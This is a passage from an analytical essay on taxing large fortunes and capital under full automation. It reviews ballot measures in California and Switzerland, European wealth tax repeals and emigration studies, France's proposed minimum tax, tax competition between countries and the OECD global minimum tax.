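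The margin was small enough that either money or design could have decided the result. A version that kept the support of the teachers and the governor might have passed despite the advertising, and the flawed version might have passed if the two campaigns had had equal budgets. Design explains much less of the vote on Proposition 42, because voters who merely thought the billionaire tax was badly written had no reason to outlaw better-written ones too. The Yes campaign said about 80 percent of Californians have savings, so many of Proposition 42's supporters probably thought they were protecting their own, a message that cost a great deal to spread.

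### The Swiss landslide

Switzerland held a comparable vote a year earlier, on 30 November 2025. The youth wing of the Social Democrats proposed a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, with the revenue reserved for climate policy. Although only around 2,500 people in the country had fortunes that large, 78 percent of voters rejected the proposal, and it failed in every canton.

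Its opponents warned that heirs would have to sell family firms to pay the tax and that the rich would leave before they died. Peter Spuhler, the main owner of the train maker Stadler Rail, publicly threatened to emigrate. The rate was provocative, but a proposal with a lower rate had done little better in 2015. It would have taxed estates above 2 million francs at 20 percent, mostly to fund old-age pensions, and 71 percent of voters rejected it.

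The Swiss accept some taxation of wealth, since every canton charges a modest wealth tax each year, but they rejected a 50 percent inheritance tax by a landslide. At a 5 percent return, that tax would be almost exactly enough to hold wealth shares steady. California's proposed tax was far too weak to do so, and it lost narrowly. Two countries are too few to show that stronger taxes generally lose by more.

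### Voters who live on transfers

Full automation would remove some of voters' reasons for not taxing large fortunes, since nobody would fear losing a job or hope to get rich by working. In the Meltzer–Richard model, a median voter without earnings chooses the tax rate that raises the most revenue. The model therefore implies that a country where most people lived on government payments would tax its owners at that rate.

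Retired people are the closest thing to such voters today. In the AP Voter Poll, about seven in ten Californians aged 65 and over said they had voted against Proposition 40, while a majority of those under 30 said they had voted for it. Income made less difference than age, with about half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supporting the tax and close to six in ten of those with higher incomes opposing it. Meltzer and Richard observed that some retired people favor redistribution paid for by taxes on wages but want low taxes on capital. But retired people often own a house and some shares, and a future majority with no savings would have less reason to identify with owners.

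Such a majority would have a new reason to fear that the owners might leave. The top 2 percent of California's taxpayers pay about half of its income tax, and several of the groups that opposed the billionaire tax, such as teachers and clinics, depend on that money. They worried that the tax would leave less for them later. The healthcare workers also depend on public money but drew the opposite conclusion. But if every household lived on a monthly payment financed by a few thousand owners, a threat by those owners to leave would frighten nearly everyone.

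Even an unafraid majority might set the tax rate too low, because the rate that Korinek and Lockwood calculate is best for the majority's own consumption can still let the reinvestors pull ahead. Voters might see little to complain about, since their payments would grow every year. The voter in the Meltzer–Richard model cares only about consumption and leisure. Real voters may also care who runs the country, but they would have to care enough to accept smaller payments later to hold the owners back now.

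## European wealth taxes: why most were repealed and how many owners left

Voters in California and Switzerland heard that the rich would leave if taxed. Europe offers the best evidence on whether they would, because many of its governments taxed large fortunes every year for much of the twentieth century, and a few kept records thorough enough for economists to count who left.

### Twelve taxes in 1990, four in 2017

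Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a yearly tax on individuals' net wealth in 1990, and four did in 2017, according to *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD* (2018). Austria ended its tax in 1994, Denmark and Germany in 1997, the Netherlands in 2001, Finland, Iceland and Luxembourg in 2006, and Sweden in 2007. That left France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, and France replaced its tax with a much narrower one at the start of 2018.

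Not all of these repeals were lasting or complete. Iceland brought its tax back from 2010 to 2014 as an emergency measure after the financial crisis. The Netherlands abolished its tax mostly in name. From 2001 the Dutch government assumed that savings and investments earned 4 percent a year, whatever they actually earned, and taxed this assumed income at 30 percent. The OECD's *Net wealth tax design issues* points out that this amounted to a wealth tax of 1.2 percent.

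None of these taxes raised much money. In 2016 the four that remained raised between 0.2 percent of GDP (Spain) and 1 percent (Switzerland). Revenue in most countries stayed flat or fell over the decades, although household wealth in eight large economies grew by almost 80 percent relative to national income between 1970 and 2010. The OECD attributes the lack of revenue growth to changes in the taxes' design, outdated property values, avoidance and evasion. Low revenue also made repeal easier, because governments had little money to replace.

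Governments that repealed their taxes often cited capital flight. In the best-documented cases it was at most part of the story.

### What ended the taxes

Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax because of a court ruling about valuation, not because owners emigrated. Tax offices valued shares and bank deposits at current prices but land and buildings at prices from 1964, or from 1935 in the former East Germany. A family with a million marks in bonds therefore owed several times as much as a family with a house worth a million. On 22 June 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this violated equal treatment and gave parliament until the end of 1996 to fix it. Revaluing every property would have been slow and expensive, and Helmut Kohl's government disliked the tax, so it let the deadline pass. The law was never repealed, but nobody has paid the tax since.

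The judges also wrote that taxes on wealth and income together should take no more than roughly half of the wealth's expected earnings. The tax that held shares steady in the earlier example takes exactly half when the government spends the revenue, so any additional tax on the same owners would have broken the limit. In 2006 the court said the constitution sets no general limit of one half, but it didn't say how high taxes may go.

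Sweden's wealth tax exempted the kinds of assets that made up the largest fortunes. The rate was 1.5 percent above a threshold. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taxing Top Wealth* that the law fully exempted private businesses in which the taxpayer owned more than 25 percent, and from 1991 it also exempted unlisted shares and those on the stock exchange's list for smaller companies. The richest 2 percent of households ended up paying about 0.5 percent of their net wealth. Yet in 1999 the tax applied to the richest 8 percent, so a dentist with a villa and some listed shares could owe the full rate on most of that wealth while an industrialist owed nothing on the family firm.

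A center-right coalition unexpectedly won Sweden's 2006 election and abolished the wealth tax from January 2007. Its main argument was that the tax drove entrepreneurs abroad, and a leading campaigner for repeal cited the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and H&M, who had all moved away. But in the years just before the repeal, slightly more wealthy people moved to Sweden than left it.

France introduced its wealth tax in 1982, dropped it in 1986 and restored it in 1989. France too exempted owners who ran their own firm and held at least a quarter of it. Slightly less than 1 percent of households paid the tax, and it raised 0.5 percent of all tax revenue. In 2018 Emmanuel Macron's government replaced it with a tax on real estate alone, arguing that the old tax drove investors away and that money does more good in companies than in houses. Of all the repeals, this one would suit reinvestors best,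 because their wealth consists mainly of companies, which the French tax no longer covers.

Spain effectively suspended its wealth tax in 2008 by giving every taxpayer a credit equal to the whole bill, then began charging it again in 2011 because the government was short of money. The return was supposed to be temporary, but the tax is still in place. A much higher threshold cut the number of payers from 981,498 in 2007 to 188,680 in 2015. Regions may reduce the tax, and Madrid reduced it to zero. In 2022 the national government responded with a second tax on fortunes above 3 million euros, from which owners could subtract whatever they had paid their region, so most of the money Madrid had chosen not to collect went to the national treasury.

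The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, attributes the decline of these taxes to poor design, poor administration and a change in political ideas. It finds little evidence that they damaged the economy, partly because they were so easy to avoid. This finding offers little reassurance about a stronger tax, because owners have little reason to leave over a tax they hardly pay.

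Lobbying probably did more to shape the taxes than to end them, though it is hard to separate from honest worry about investment. Ten of the 13 European wealth taxes in a survey that Jakobsen and colleagues cite exempted business assets wholly or in part, usually with the stated aim of supporting enterprise. Once the biggest owners had their exemption, the upper middle class paid much of the tax, and it was easy to find voters who wanted it repealed.

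### Why Switzerland and Norway kept theirs

Swiss cantons introduced wealth taxes between 1840 and 1970, and federal law now requires every canton to levy one. Thresholds are low, ranging in 2014 from 25,000 francs in Obwalden to 200,000 in Ticino, and about 30 percent of taxpayers in the canton of Bern owed something. With so many people paying, the tax raised 3.7 percent of all Swiss tax revenue in 2016, and a canton that repealed it would have to collect the money from much the same people in some other way. Switzerland doesn't tax private investors' capital gains, and the OECD suggests that the wealth tax partly makes up for this. Rates are mostly below 1 percent, so an owner earning a 5 percent return can still keep and reinvest most of it.

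Norway has had a national wealth tax since 1892 and shares the revenue with its municipalities. About 11 percent of taxpayers paid it in 2016. Unlike Sweden's wealth tax, Norway's covers private businesses. It values unlisted shares from the firm's books, which put them at about 70 percent of their market value on average in 2021.

The wealth tax is also the only yearly tax that some wealthy Norwegians owe in their own name. These are owners who leave everything in a holding company, as a reinvestor would. Wealthy Norwegians usually own their shares through such a company, which pays no tax when it sells shares at a profit, and the owner pays tax on dividends only when taking money out. The case for the tax is stronger because Norway abolished its inheritance tax in 2014.

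Norway's wealth tax is less politically secure than its age suggests. Labour, in government since 2021, wants to keep it, while the Conservatives and the Progress Party want to abolish it (Vangsnes 2026, *Liten grunn til å tro at han vil våge å gjøre det*). In June 2026 a tax commission tried to find a compromise that could survive a change of government. It recommended a lower wealth tax and a higher threshold (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Slik vil skattekommisjonen endre skattene*). The Progress Party stayed out of the agreement, the member from the far-left Red party walked out, and most of the report's dozen or more dissents concerned the wealth tax.

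### Counting departures from Sweden and Denmark

Jakobsen and colleagues used Sweden's repeal as an experiment, comparing the richest 2 percent of households, who had paid the tax, with those between the richest 10 and 20 percent, who had not. Emigration in the two groups had moved up and down together before the repeal. Afterwards it fell by 30 percent among the richest, so the tax had been causing nearly a third of their departures.

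A third amounts to few people here, because only about one in 500 of them left each year. For each percentage point of tax on their whole net wealth, yearly departures rose by 0.17 percentage points. Larger fortunes were somewhat more mobile, with an effect of 0.30 points when people were weighted by their wealth. Denmark cut its top rate from 2.2 to 1 percent from 1989 and abolished the tax in 1997, and departures there responded about as strongly as in Sweden. This helps confirm the Swedish result, because Denmark did tax business assets. The Danish tax also reduced arrivals of wealthy people by about 0.05 points a year.

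Together these effects cost a country 0.22 percent of its wealthy residents a year for each point of tax. The loss doesn't add up forever, because people also drop out of the wealthy group by dying or losing money, and newcomers replace them. If someone spends T years in the group on average, the long-run loss is about

0.22 × (T + 1)/2 percent.

The published result, a loss of 1.8 percent, implies that T is about 15 years.

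The effect on the whole economy is smaller still. Firms controlled by the richest 2 percent produce about 15 percent of Sweden's value added (the value of output minus purchased inputs). When an owner emigrated, the value added of their firms fell by about 34 percent. So if raising the tax by one percentage point drives out 1.8 percent of these owners, the economy loses roughly 0.018 × 0.34 × 0.15, or 0.09 percent of its value added. The full calculation gives 0.10 percent.

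Even that figure is probably too high. Nearly all of the damage came from firms that disappeared from the register, and other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of those. The workers' earnings fell by 4.3 percent and their risk of unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points. About 40 percent of the wealthy emigrants were living in Sweden again after five years.

### Norway's rush of 2022

Norway is a rare case of a country raising its wealth tax. In November 2021 a new government announced that the rate would rise in 2022 from 0.85 to 0.95 percent, and to 1.1 percent on wealth above 20 million kroner, or about $2 million. At the same time, it raised the tax on dividends from 31.64 to 35.2 percent.

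*Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) compares Norwegian households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate barely changed. In the richer group, the share leaving each year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent in 2022, while the share in the other group hardly changed. Those who left were worth 568 million kroner on average, about twice as much as those who stayed, and had paid around 2.3 percent of all Norwegian wealth tax the year before.

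Blandhol also followed firms whose owners emigrated. Over the three years after the owners left, revenue was 12.6 percent lower relative to firms whose owners stayed. It is too early to see what happened to firms whose owners left because of the tax increase, so the study uses owners who left before it, between 2016 and 2020. Some may have emigrated because business was already going badly, in which case the move didn't cause the whole loss.

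To estimate the long-run effects, Blandhol built a model in which entrepreneurs choose where to live and where to operate, and the foreign country charges no tax. In it, the Norwegian increase eventually reduces national output by 1.3 percent and wealth tax revenue by more than 80 percent. Output falls much less than revenue because many emigrants keep running their Norwegian firms from abroad, and because their fortunes grow faster once they stop paying the tax. Capital, adjusted for how productively owners use it, falls by 77 percent among owners living in Norway and rises by 79 percent among those abroad.

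That forecast is fairly reassuring for a government concerned about jobs, but dismal for one that wants to stop reinvestors from outgrowing everyone else, because the factories stay while their owners move beyond the reach of the tax and grow richer than before. It is only a model's forecast, though, and while it predicts a fall in revenue, revenue so far seems to have risen. Aktuellt i Politiken's *Norska skatteintäkter ökade med skatt på miljardärer* reports that Norwegian tax revenue rose after the increase even though several billionaires left. The newspaper belongs to Sweden's Social Democrats, who are not neutral on the subject.

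### Wealth that shrinks without moving

A wealth tax can reduce the taxable wealth of owners who stay in the country. In 2020 Katrine Jakobsen, Kristian Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and Gabriel Zucman studied this effect in Denmark. The 1989 reform doubled the tax-free amount for married couples but not for single people, so they compared the two groups. Among the very rich, they compared people whose wealth tax fell with people who gained nothing from the cut because a ceiling already limited their total tax bill. In both comparisons, taxable wealth grew faster for the people whose tax had fallen, and the effect was larger among the very rich.

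That study's long-run estimate is that one more percentage point of tax lowers the taxable wealth of people who stay by roughly a third. Jakobsen and colleagues combine this estimate with their own results to calculate how much of an extra dollar of wealth tax the government keeps. Migration costs it 22 cents, mostly in lost income tax, and the reactions of people who stay cost another 54 cents, leaving 24 cents.

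This is a poor way to raise money, but it may restrain reinvestors better than it seems to, depending on why the wealth is missing. If the tax cuts a fortune's annual growth from 5 percent to 4 percent, the fortune will be a quarter smaller after 30 years than it would have been, even if its owner changes nothing. Some owners will also spend more because saving earns them less. A tax on reinvestors is meant to have both effects. But it does not restrain owners whose wealth is missing only from their tax returns, because that wealth keeps growing.

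Swiss evidence suggests that hiding wealth can be a large part of the response to a wealth tax. In 2022 Marius Brülhart, Jonathan Gruber, Matthias Krapf and Kurt Schmidheiny compared cantons that had changed their wealth tax rates by different amounts. A cut of one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. Extra saving can't explain much of this, because paying one point less tax for six years adds only about 6 percent to a fortune. In tax records from Lucerne and Bern, people moving in accounted for 24 percent of the increase and rising house prices for 20 percent. Most of the rest was probably wealth that people already owned but had not declared. A 2016 version of the study found a smaller but still large effect, with a rate increase of 0.1 percentage points lowering reported wealth by 3.4 percent in cantonal totals and by 2.3 percent in individual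 tax records.

Swiss banks don't report their domestic customers' balances to the tax office, whereas Swedish banks reported theirs every year. The same tax rate will therefore reduce declared wealth far more in Switzerland than in Sweden, even if people in both countries mind paying equally.

### How all the figures can be right

Side by side, the results look as if they describe different species.

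| Country | What the economists measured | Effect of one percentage point of tax |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yearly departures | 0.17 points more |
| Sweden and Denmark | Number of wealthy residents, long run | 1.8 percent fewer |
| Norway | Departures in the year of the increase | About 10 points more |
| Denmark | Taxable wealth of those who stay, long run | About a third less |
| Switzerland | Reported wealth after six years | 43 percent more when the tax falls |

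Most of the gaps between the estimates exist because they measure different things. The Swiss figure includes any response that changes a tax return, even a move to the next canton, which is much easier than a move abroad. The Danish figure leaves out emigrants and covers decades of slower growth. Neither contradicts the finding that few people leave the country.

The Norwegian and Swedish figures are harder to reconcile, because both count yearly departures and the Norwegian one is about 60 times larger. Part of the difference comes from scaling. The Norwegian tax rose by only a quarter of a percentage point for the households concerned, so the table multiplies the observed response by four to show the effect of a one-point rise. It also attributes to the wealth tax any departures caused by the higher dividend tax. Blandhol also studied much richer people than the Swedish top 2 percent.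 A treaty allowed them to escape Norwegian tax from the day they settled in Switzerland, instead of after three years. Many also probably hurried to leave in 2022 because they expected the government to make leaving more expensive. Blandhol therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the long-run response.

The duration of the rush matters more than its size. If it ended within a year, Norway had a one-time loss of about 2.5 percent of its richest households. If departures continued at the 2022 rate, the formula used for Sweden implies that Norway would eventually lose about a fifth of these households because of a tax increase of a quarter of a percentage point.

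The findings for firms also differ. Swedish firms that survived their owner's departure did about as well as before, while the Norwegian ones lost revenue. Norway's residence rules might explain the difference, but nobody has shown that they do, and Sweden had residence rules too. To escape Norwegian tax, an owner has to spend fewer than 61 days a year in the country and own no home there, which limits how often they can visit the firm.

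### Charging owners who leave

An exit tax makes emigrating expensive. When an owner leaves, the tax office treats their shares as sold that day at the market price and taxes the profit. Suppose a founder's shares cost almost nothing and are now worth 100 million kroner. At Norway's present rate of 37.84 percent, the founder would owe nearly 38 million. An owner who paid 100 million for the same shares last month would owe nothing, because this kind of exit tax applies to gains, not wealth.

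For most owners such a tax merely brings forward a bill that would have arrived when they sold. Reinvestors may never sell, so for them it is a new cost. How well it holds them depends on the yearly tax they would escape. If the exit tax takes a fraction e of a fortune and the wealth tax takes t a year, leaving pays off after N years, where

(1 − e)(1 + r)^N = (1 + r − t)^N.

Suppose our founder earns a 5 percent return and moves to a country with no wealth tax. At Norway's wealth tax rate of 1.1 percent, the founder would have to stay abroad for 45 years to make up for the exit tax. This would fall to 20 years if Norway charged 2.5 percent, the rate that can hold the reinvestors' share steady at this return.

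The effect of an exit tax depends largely on its details. Until 29 November 2022, a Norwegian could leave with untaxed gains, wait five years and then realize them tax-free. The government closed this route on the day it announced the change, so that nobody could leave in between. But owners could still postpone payment indefinitely by not selling, as a reinvestor would. Under a further reform, people who have left since 20 March 2024 must pay within twelve years, whether or not they sell. France still has a loophole like Norway's old one, since it cancels the tax for emigrants who keep their shares for two years, or five if the holding is large.

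Sweden had no exit tax but tried to keep taxing emigrants after they left. It could treat them as residents for five years if they kept strong economic ties, and could tax gains they realized within ten years of leaving. Emigrants also still owed wealth tax on assets in Sweden, but Sweden enforced this weakly, and a year after leaving they were reporting 94 percent less taxable wealth there.

Nobody has yet measured the effect of Norway's tighter exit tax, and the prospect of it may have increased departures in 2022. In Blandhol's model, a tax of 1 percent on the value of an emigrant's firm raises output because it mainly keeps the most productive owners from leaving. Wealth tax revenue still falls by 85 percent, compared with 88 percent without the exit tax. Norway now charges far more than 1 percent, so the simulation is little guide to the effects of a severe exit tax. Norway may not keep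 its exit tax this severe for long, since the 2026 commission also recommended softening it somewhat.

### France's 2 percent minimum tax

Gabriel Zucman, who co-wrote the Danish study, has proposed a tax designed to avoid the mistakes of earlier wealth taxes. It would apply to the about 1,800 households in France worth more than 100 million euros, and it would cover all their assets, including their companies. Anyone whose other personal taxes came to less than 2 percent of their wealth would pay the difference.

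The minimum tax is meant to reach profits that stay inside companies. In 2023 economists at the Institut des politiques publiques in Paris counted such profits as their owners' income and found that the richest 0.1 percent of French households paid about 46 percent of their income in tax, but the richest 75 households paid only about 26 percent. An owner worth a billion euros might earn 5 percent, leave nearly all of it in a holding company and pay 2 million in personal taxes. The minimum tax would add 18 million, cutting the fortune's growth from 4.8 percent a year to 3 percent. The fortune of someone who reinvests half of an untaxed 5 percent return grows by 2.5 percent a year. Few current proposals would come so close to closing the gap between these growth rates, at least for fortunes above the tax's threshold and while returns stay modest.

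Critics object that founders of young companies can be worth billions on paper without having any cash. The founders of Mistral, France's leading AI company, became the standard example. Zucman replied that they could pay in shares. Opponents also expect owners to leave, though the version in parliament would have kept taxing emigrants for five years. They also doubt that the Constitutional Council would accept the tax, because it has previously required a wealth tax to have a ceiling related to the owner's income. Such a ceiling benefits owners who reinvest, because they can keep their personal income as low as they like.

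The National Assembly passed the tax in February 2025, the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down in October during the debate on the 2026 budget. Polls that autumn found that large majorities of the public supported the tax, with Ifop putting support at 86 percent.

The argument resumed a year later, and on 16 October 2026 the Assembly rejected several versions of the minimum tax and a proposal to bring back the old wealth tax (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026). Deputies traded insults, and much of the debate was really about the 2027 presidential election, according to Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026). On 6 November the Assembly rejected the entire revenue half of the budget (Journal du Net, *L'Assemblée nationale rejette la partie recettes du budget*, 2026). Left-wing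 senators tried once more, but on 24 November the Senate's right and center majority rejected both taxes again (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026). The tax's next real chance is probably the presidential election.

So France hasn't tested whether its billionaires would leave. The tax was very popular in polls but still failed in parliament, which shows that majority support among the public doesn't guarantee a tax will pass.

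### From 2 percent to 50 percent

Most owners have stayed at the tax rates that Europe has tried, including nearly 98 percent of the very rich in Norway's worst year. At a 5 percent return, the tax that holds shares steady is 1.25 to 2.5 percent, a range that includes Denmark's top rate of 2.2 percent until 1989. The evidence suggests that a tax of that size could meet the third condition, that owners can't escape by moving. But exemptions let many owners pay far less than the official rates, so the evidence is weaker than those rates suggest. The Swedish and Danish estimates also come entirely from tax cuts, and people may react more strongly to an increase.

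The estimates are no use for tax rates far above those. Applying the Norwegian estimate to a 10 percent wealth tax would imply that everyone leaves within a year. Applying the Swedish estimate to the 50 percent tax that would be necessary at a 100 percent return would imply that 88 percent of the rich leave in the long run. I wouldn't trust either number, because both extend a straight line far beyond the data.

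There are good reasons to expect a stronger response. An owner who moves gives up friends, schools and familiar surroundings whatever the tax rate, but gains more from moving when the tax is higher. An owner who escapes a 2.5 percent tax while earning a 5 percent return takes about 29 years to become twice as rich as one who stays. With a 50 percent tax and a 100 percent return, it takes less than two and a half years. The reinvestors are also unlikely to be as attached to home as the average rich Swede, since by definition they care about growth above nearly everything else. Some of them will be companies or trusts, which don't have these personal ties.

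They also stay rich for longer. The finding that one point of tax reduces a country's wealthy population by only 1.8 percent assumes that people stay wealthy for about 15 years before others replace them. If people typically stayed wealthy for 50 years, the same yearly departures would add up to a loss of 5.6 percent.

Exit taxes weaken in the same way. At a 100 percent return, an owner who paid Norway's 37.84 percent exit tax to escape a 50 percent wealth tax would recover the cost in about 20 months. To make leaving unprofitable for ten years, the exit tax would have to take 94 percent of the fortune, which is close to expropriation.

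## Competition between states for capital

Owners can escape some taxes without emigrating by building their next factory abroad. Governments mostly tax company profits and business property where the business operates, and many reinvestors will be companies. Building abroad doesn't avoid a wealth tax like Norway's, which covers residents' assets worldwide, as long as the tax office can find those assets. When governments lower taxes to attract or keep mobile capital, economists call it tax competition.

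### What a country loses by taxing alone

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates described local officials who keep taxes low to attract business and then spend too little on public services. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) and *A theory of interregional tax competition* (Wilson, 1986) modeled this idea formally. In the simplest version, many places share a fixed stock of capital that can move freely among them, and each place also has something that can't move, such as land or workers.

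Firms in a country add capital until the last dollar of it produces just enough each year to pay the tax t and leave the owner the return r available elsewhere. For two countries, A and B, capital stops moving when

F_A − t_A = F_B − t_B = r,

where F is what one more dollar of capital produces in a year, before tax.

Suppose countries A and B each have $100 billion of capital that earns 5 percent a year. Every extra $10 billion in a country lowers the return there by one percentage point, because there are fewer workers for each machine. If A alone introduces a yearly tax of 2 percent on capital, owners move $10 billion to B. Capital then earns 6 percent before tax in A and 4 percent in B, so owners keep 4 percent in both. The table compares this with the cases where A is a tiny part of the world economy and where every country charges the tax.

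| Who charges the 2% tax | Capital in A | Owners' return after tax | A's revenue | Change in A's wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100bn | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| A alone, with one equal rival | $90bn | 4% | $1.8bn | −$0.95bn |
| A alone, as a tiny country | $80bn | 5% | $1.6bn | −$1.8bn |
| Every country | $100bn | 3% | $2bn | 0 |

A tiny country can't change the return that owners get in the rest of the world, so its own workers pay the whole tax on capital through lower wages, and they lose more than the government collects. At that point, another dollar of revenue would cost them about $1.33, and a government that cares about them will leave useful services unfunded. Every other government does the same calculation, and none counts the benefit that its tax brings to the countries where the capital goes. Zodrow and Mieszkowski prove that they all set their tax rates too low. If they all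 raised the tax together, no capital would move and its owners would pay the whole tax.

For a majority that wants to slow down reinvestors, the owners' return matters more than the tax revenue. The tiny country's tax doesn't reduce that return at all, so the reinvestors' fortunes grow abroad as fast as they did before.

Full automation makes the result more extreme. In the example, capital leaves A only until the remaining machines become scarce enough to earn 2 points more than machines elsewhere. If returns don't depend on how many machines a country has, the remaining machines never earn more. Any lasting difference in tax rates then drives all the capital to the lower-tax country, limited only by how fast it can move.

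Small countries also have less reason to cooperate than large ones. In a 1999 survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, Wilson explains that a small country chooses a lower rate than a large rival because it has more capital to gain relative to its size. Its residents end up better off than the rival's. If the countries differ enough in size, the small one does better than it would without tax competition. Tariff wars, by contrast, usually favor the large country, so a tax haven has more to lose from a tax treaty than a small exporter has from a trade treaty.

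### Half a century of taxes on capital

If the model is right, taxes on capital should have fallen as borders opened, and in rich countries they did. *Capital Taxation, Development, and Globalization* (Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues, 2024) uses tax records from 154 countries to calculate the taxes collected on capital as a share of all capital income. In rich countries this rate fell from 38 or 39 percent in the late 1960s to 32 or 33 percent in the late 2010s. The rate on corporate profits alone fell from 27 to 19 percent. The worldwide rate on labor income rose from 16 to 25 percent, so average workers now pay almost as large a share of their income in tax as average owners.

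In developing countries, by contrast, the effective tax rate on capital rose from 10 percent in 1989 to 18 percent in 2018, or to 15 percent without China. In Brazil it rose from 7 to 27 percent. Bachas and colleagues attribute about a third of the overall rise to trade, which helped large corporations grow at the expense of small businesses whose income tax offices can barely track. Trade also led these countries to cut their official corporate tax rates, as the model predicts, but better collection more than made up for the cuts. An earlier draft, *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation* (2023), found that the rise was stronger in populous countries and in countries that restrict the movement of capital.

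Five decades of competition reduced rich countries' tax rates on capital by about a sixth, which is far from a collapse. The findings from developing countries are less relevant to full automation, because a country can bring its workshops and market stalls into the tax system only once, and an economy of robot factories would have none left to bring in. The figures are also averages over all owners, so they don't show that governments can tax reinvestors more heavily than everyone else.

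### How quickly owners could relocate

Trammell expects full automation to make capital much more mobile. Factories rarely move, but owners can get nearly the same result by letting the old ones wear out and building new ones elsewhere. The faster capital grows, the sooner their new investment exceeds what they left behind.

Suppose an investor has capital K in each of two countries and reinvests all returns. One country raises its tax, and from then on the investor builds only in the other. If nothing wears out and returns compound continuously at rate r, total capital after t years is 2Ke^(rt). The high-tax country still has K, and the low-tax country has the rest. The low-tax country has twice as much when total capital reaches 3K, so

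2e^(rt) = 3, or t = ln(1.5)/r.

That takes about eight years at a 5 percent return and about five months at 100 percent. After five years at 100 percent, the high-tax country would have about a third of 1 percent of the investor's capital.

Wear and obsolescence shorten the time. If capital loses a fraction d of its value each year and r is the return after that loss, the formula becomes ln(1.5)/(r + d). The old rule of thumb for d was 5 to 10 percent. Trammell cites an estimate of 30 percent for the graphics chips that run AI. That rate would cut the eight years to about 14 months, even at today's returns.

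Most legislatures need more than five months to notice a problem and pass a law about it. The high-tax country keeps its existing factories for a while and could tax them heavily. But investors elsewhere would see this and might decide not to build there.

Trammell's next reason is that factories would no longer need a workforce. A chip plant today has to be near thousands of engineers, and a country can tax it partly because the engineers don't want to move. Robots could run the same plant in a desert. Natural resources might eventually limit where factories can be built, though Trammell thinks that is a long way off.

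Production could also move to the open sea or into space. International law puts a ship under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, and a satellite under that of the country that registered it, so Trammell is only partly right that no country has jurisdiction there. An orbiting factory would need a government to register it, and governments could compete to do so by promising not to tax it. The country where the owner lives could still count the factory in a wealth tax on residents, like any other asset.

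### What holds a data center in place

Data centers are the closest thing today to the capital Trammell describes, because they need few workers once running. But developers can't build them anywhere. A large one uses as much electricity as a city, and the grid operator may take years to connect it. It also needs permits, water, fast cables and chips that only a few companies can make. Trammell notes that American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil rather than the workers.

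These needs slow relocation, but they don't necessarily keep investment at home. In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centers because of the electricity they used, and since 2022 it has approved only a limited number. Developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor instead, which became one of the busiest data center markets in Asia within a few years. Like the high-tax country in the example above, Singapore kept its existing data centers but lost much of the growth.

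If a site has cheap power, its government can tax projects there up to the value of the site's advantage over the next best one. If it taxes more than that, the next project goes elsewhere. Full automation would probably shrink that advantage, because robots could build power plants and transmission lines at other sites too. Permits would hold back construction mainly in countries that chose to be strict, and a haven would have a strong incentive to issue them quickly.

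Chips are a stronger constraint. No country can make the most advanced ones alone, because production depends on specialized firms in several countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips for security reasons. If the countries in the supply chain agreed to restrict exports to tax havens too, a haven with a zero tax rate would still have to build a chip industry from scratch to equip its data centers.

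### The 15 percent minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed to limit tax competition. In talks led by the OECD, they backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of multinational groups with yearly revenue above 750 million euros.

The design gives countries a reason to join. Suppose a group earns 100 million euros in a haven that taxes profits at 5 percent. The group then owes another 10 million to reach the 15 percent minimum. The haven can collect this through its own top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based may collect the money, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may. The haven can't save the group any money by staying below 15 percent, so it might as well collect the tax itself.

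Several low-tax places now expect to gain from this. Ireland's deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects the higher rate to raise 5 billion euros next year and 3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck wonders, though, whether governments will now compete through looser regulation and tax incentives instead.

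On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the talks agreed to exempt American companies from the global minimum tax, as the Trump administration had demanded. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) called the deal a major win for American business. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces it to a June 2025 G7 agreement that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits sufficiently. Other countries could qualify under the same test, but only the United States had done so on the day of the announcement, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

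The exemption doesn't cover the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their own borders, so American groups still owe them, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Ireland can therefore go on collecting from these groups. But if a haven decides not to charge an American group, no other country may now collect the difference under these rules, and only American law can prevent the group from paying less. Havens therefore regain some of their old reason to compete for American groups, which include most of the leading AI companies.

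Even without the exemption, the minimum tax would be too low to hold wealth shares steady. At a 5 percent return, a 15 percent tax on profits takes 0.75 percent of capital a year. In the earlier example, holding shares steady required an annual tax of between 1.25 and 2.5 percent of capital on reinvestors and no tax on other owners. The minimum tax falls on a company's profits whether or not its shareholders are reinvestors.

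The global minimum tax is also lenient on machinery. The rules exempt profit equal to a percentage of the group's payroll and physical assets in each country, which will settle at 5 percent in 2033. The exemption was meant to spare real businesses while taxing profits that exist only on paper. But a robot factory consists almost entirely of physical assets, so if it earned 5 percent on them, it could owe no top-up tax.

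### Taxing owners and customers instead

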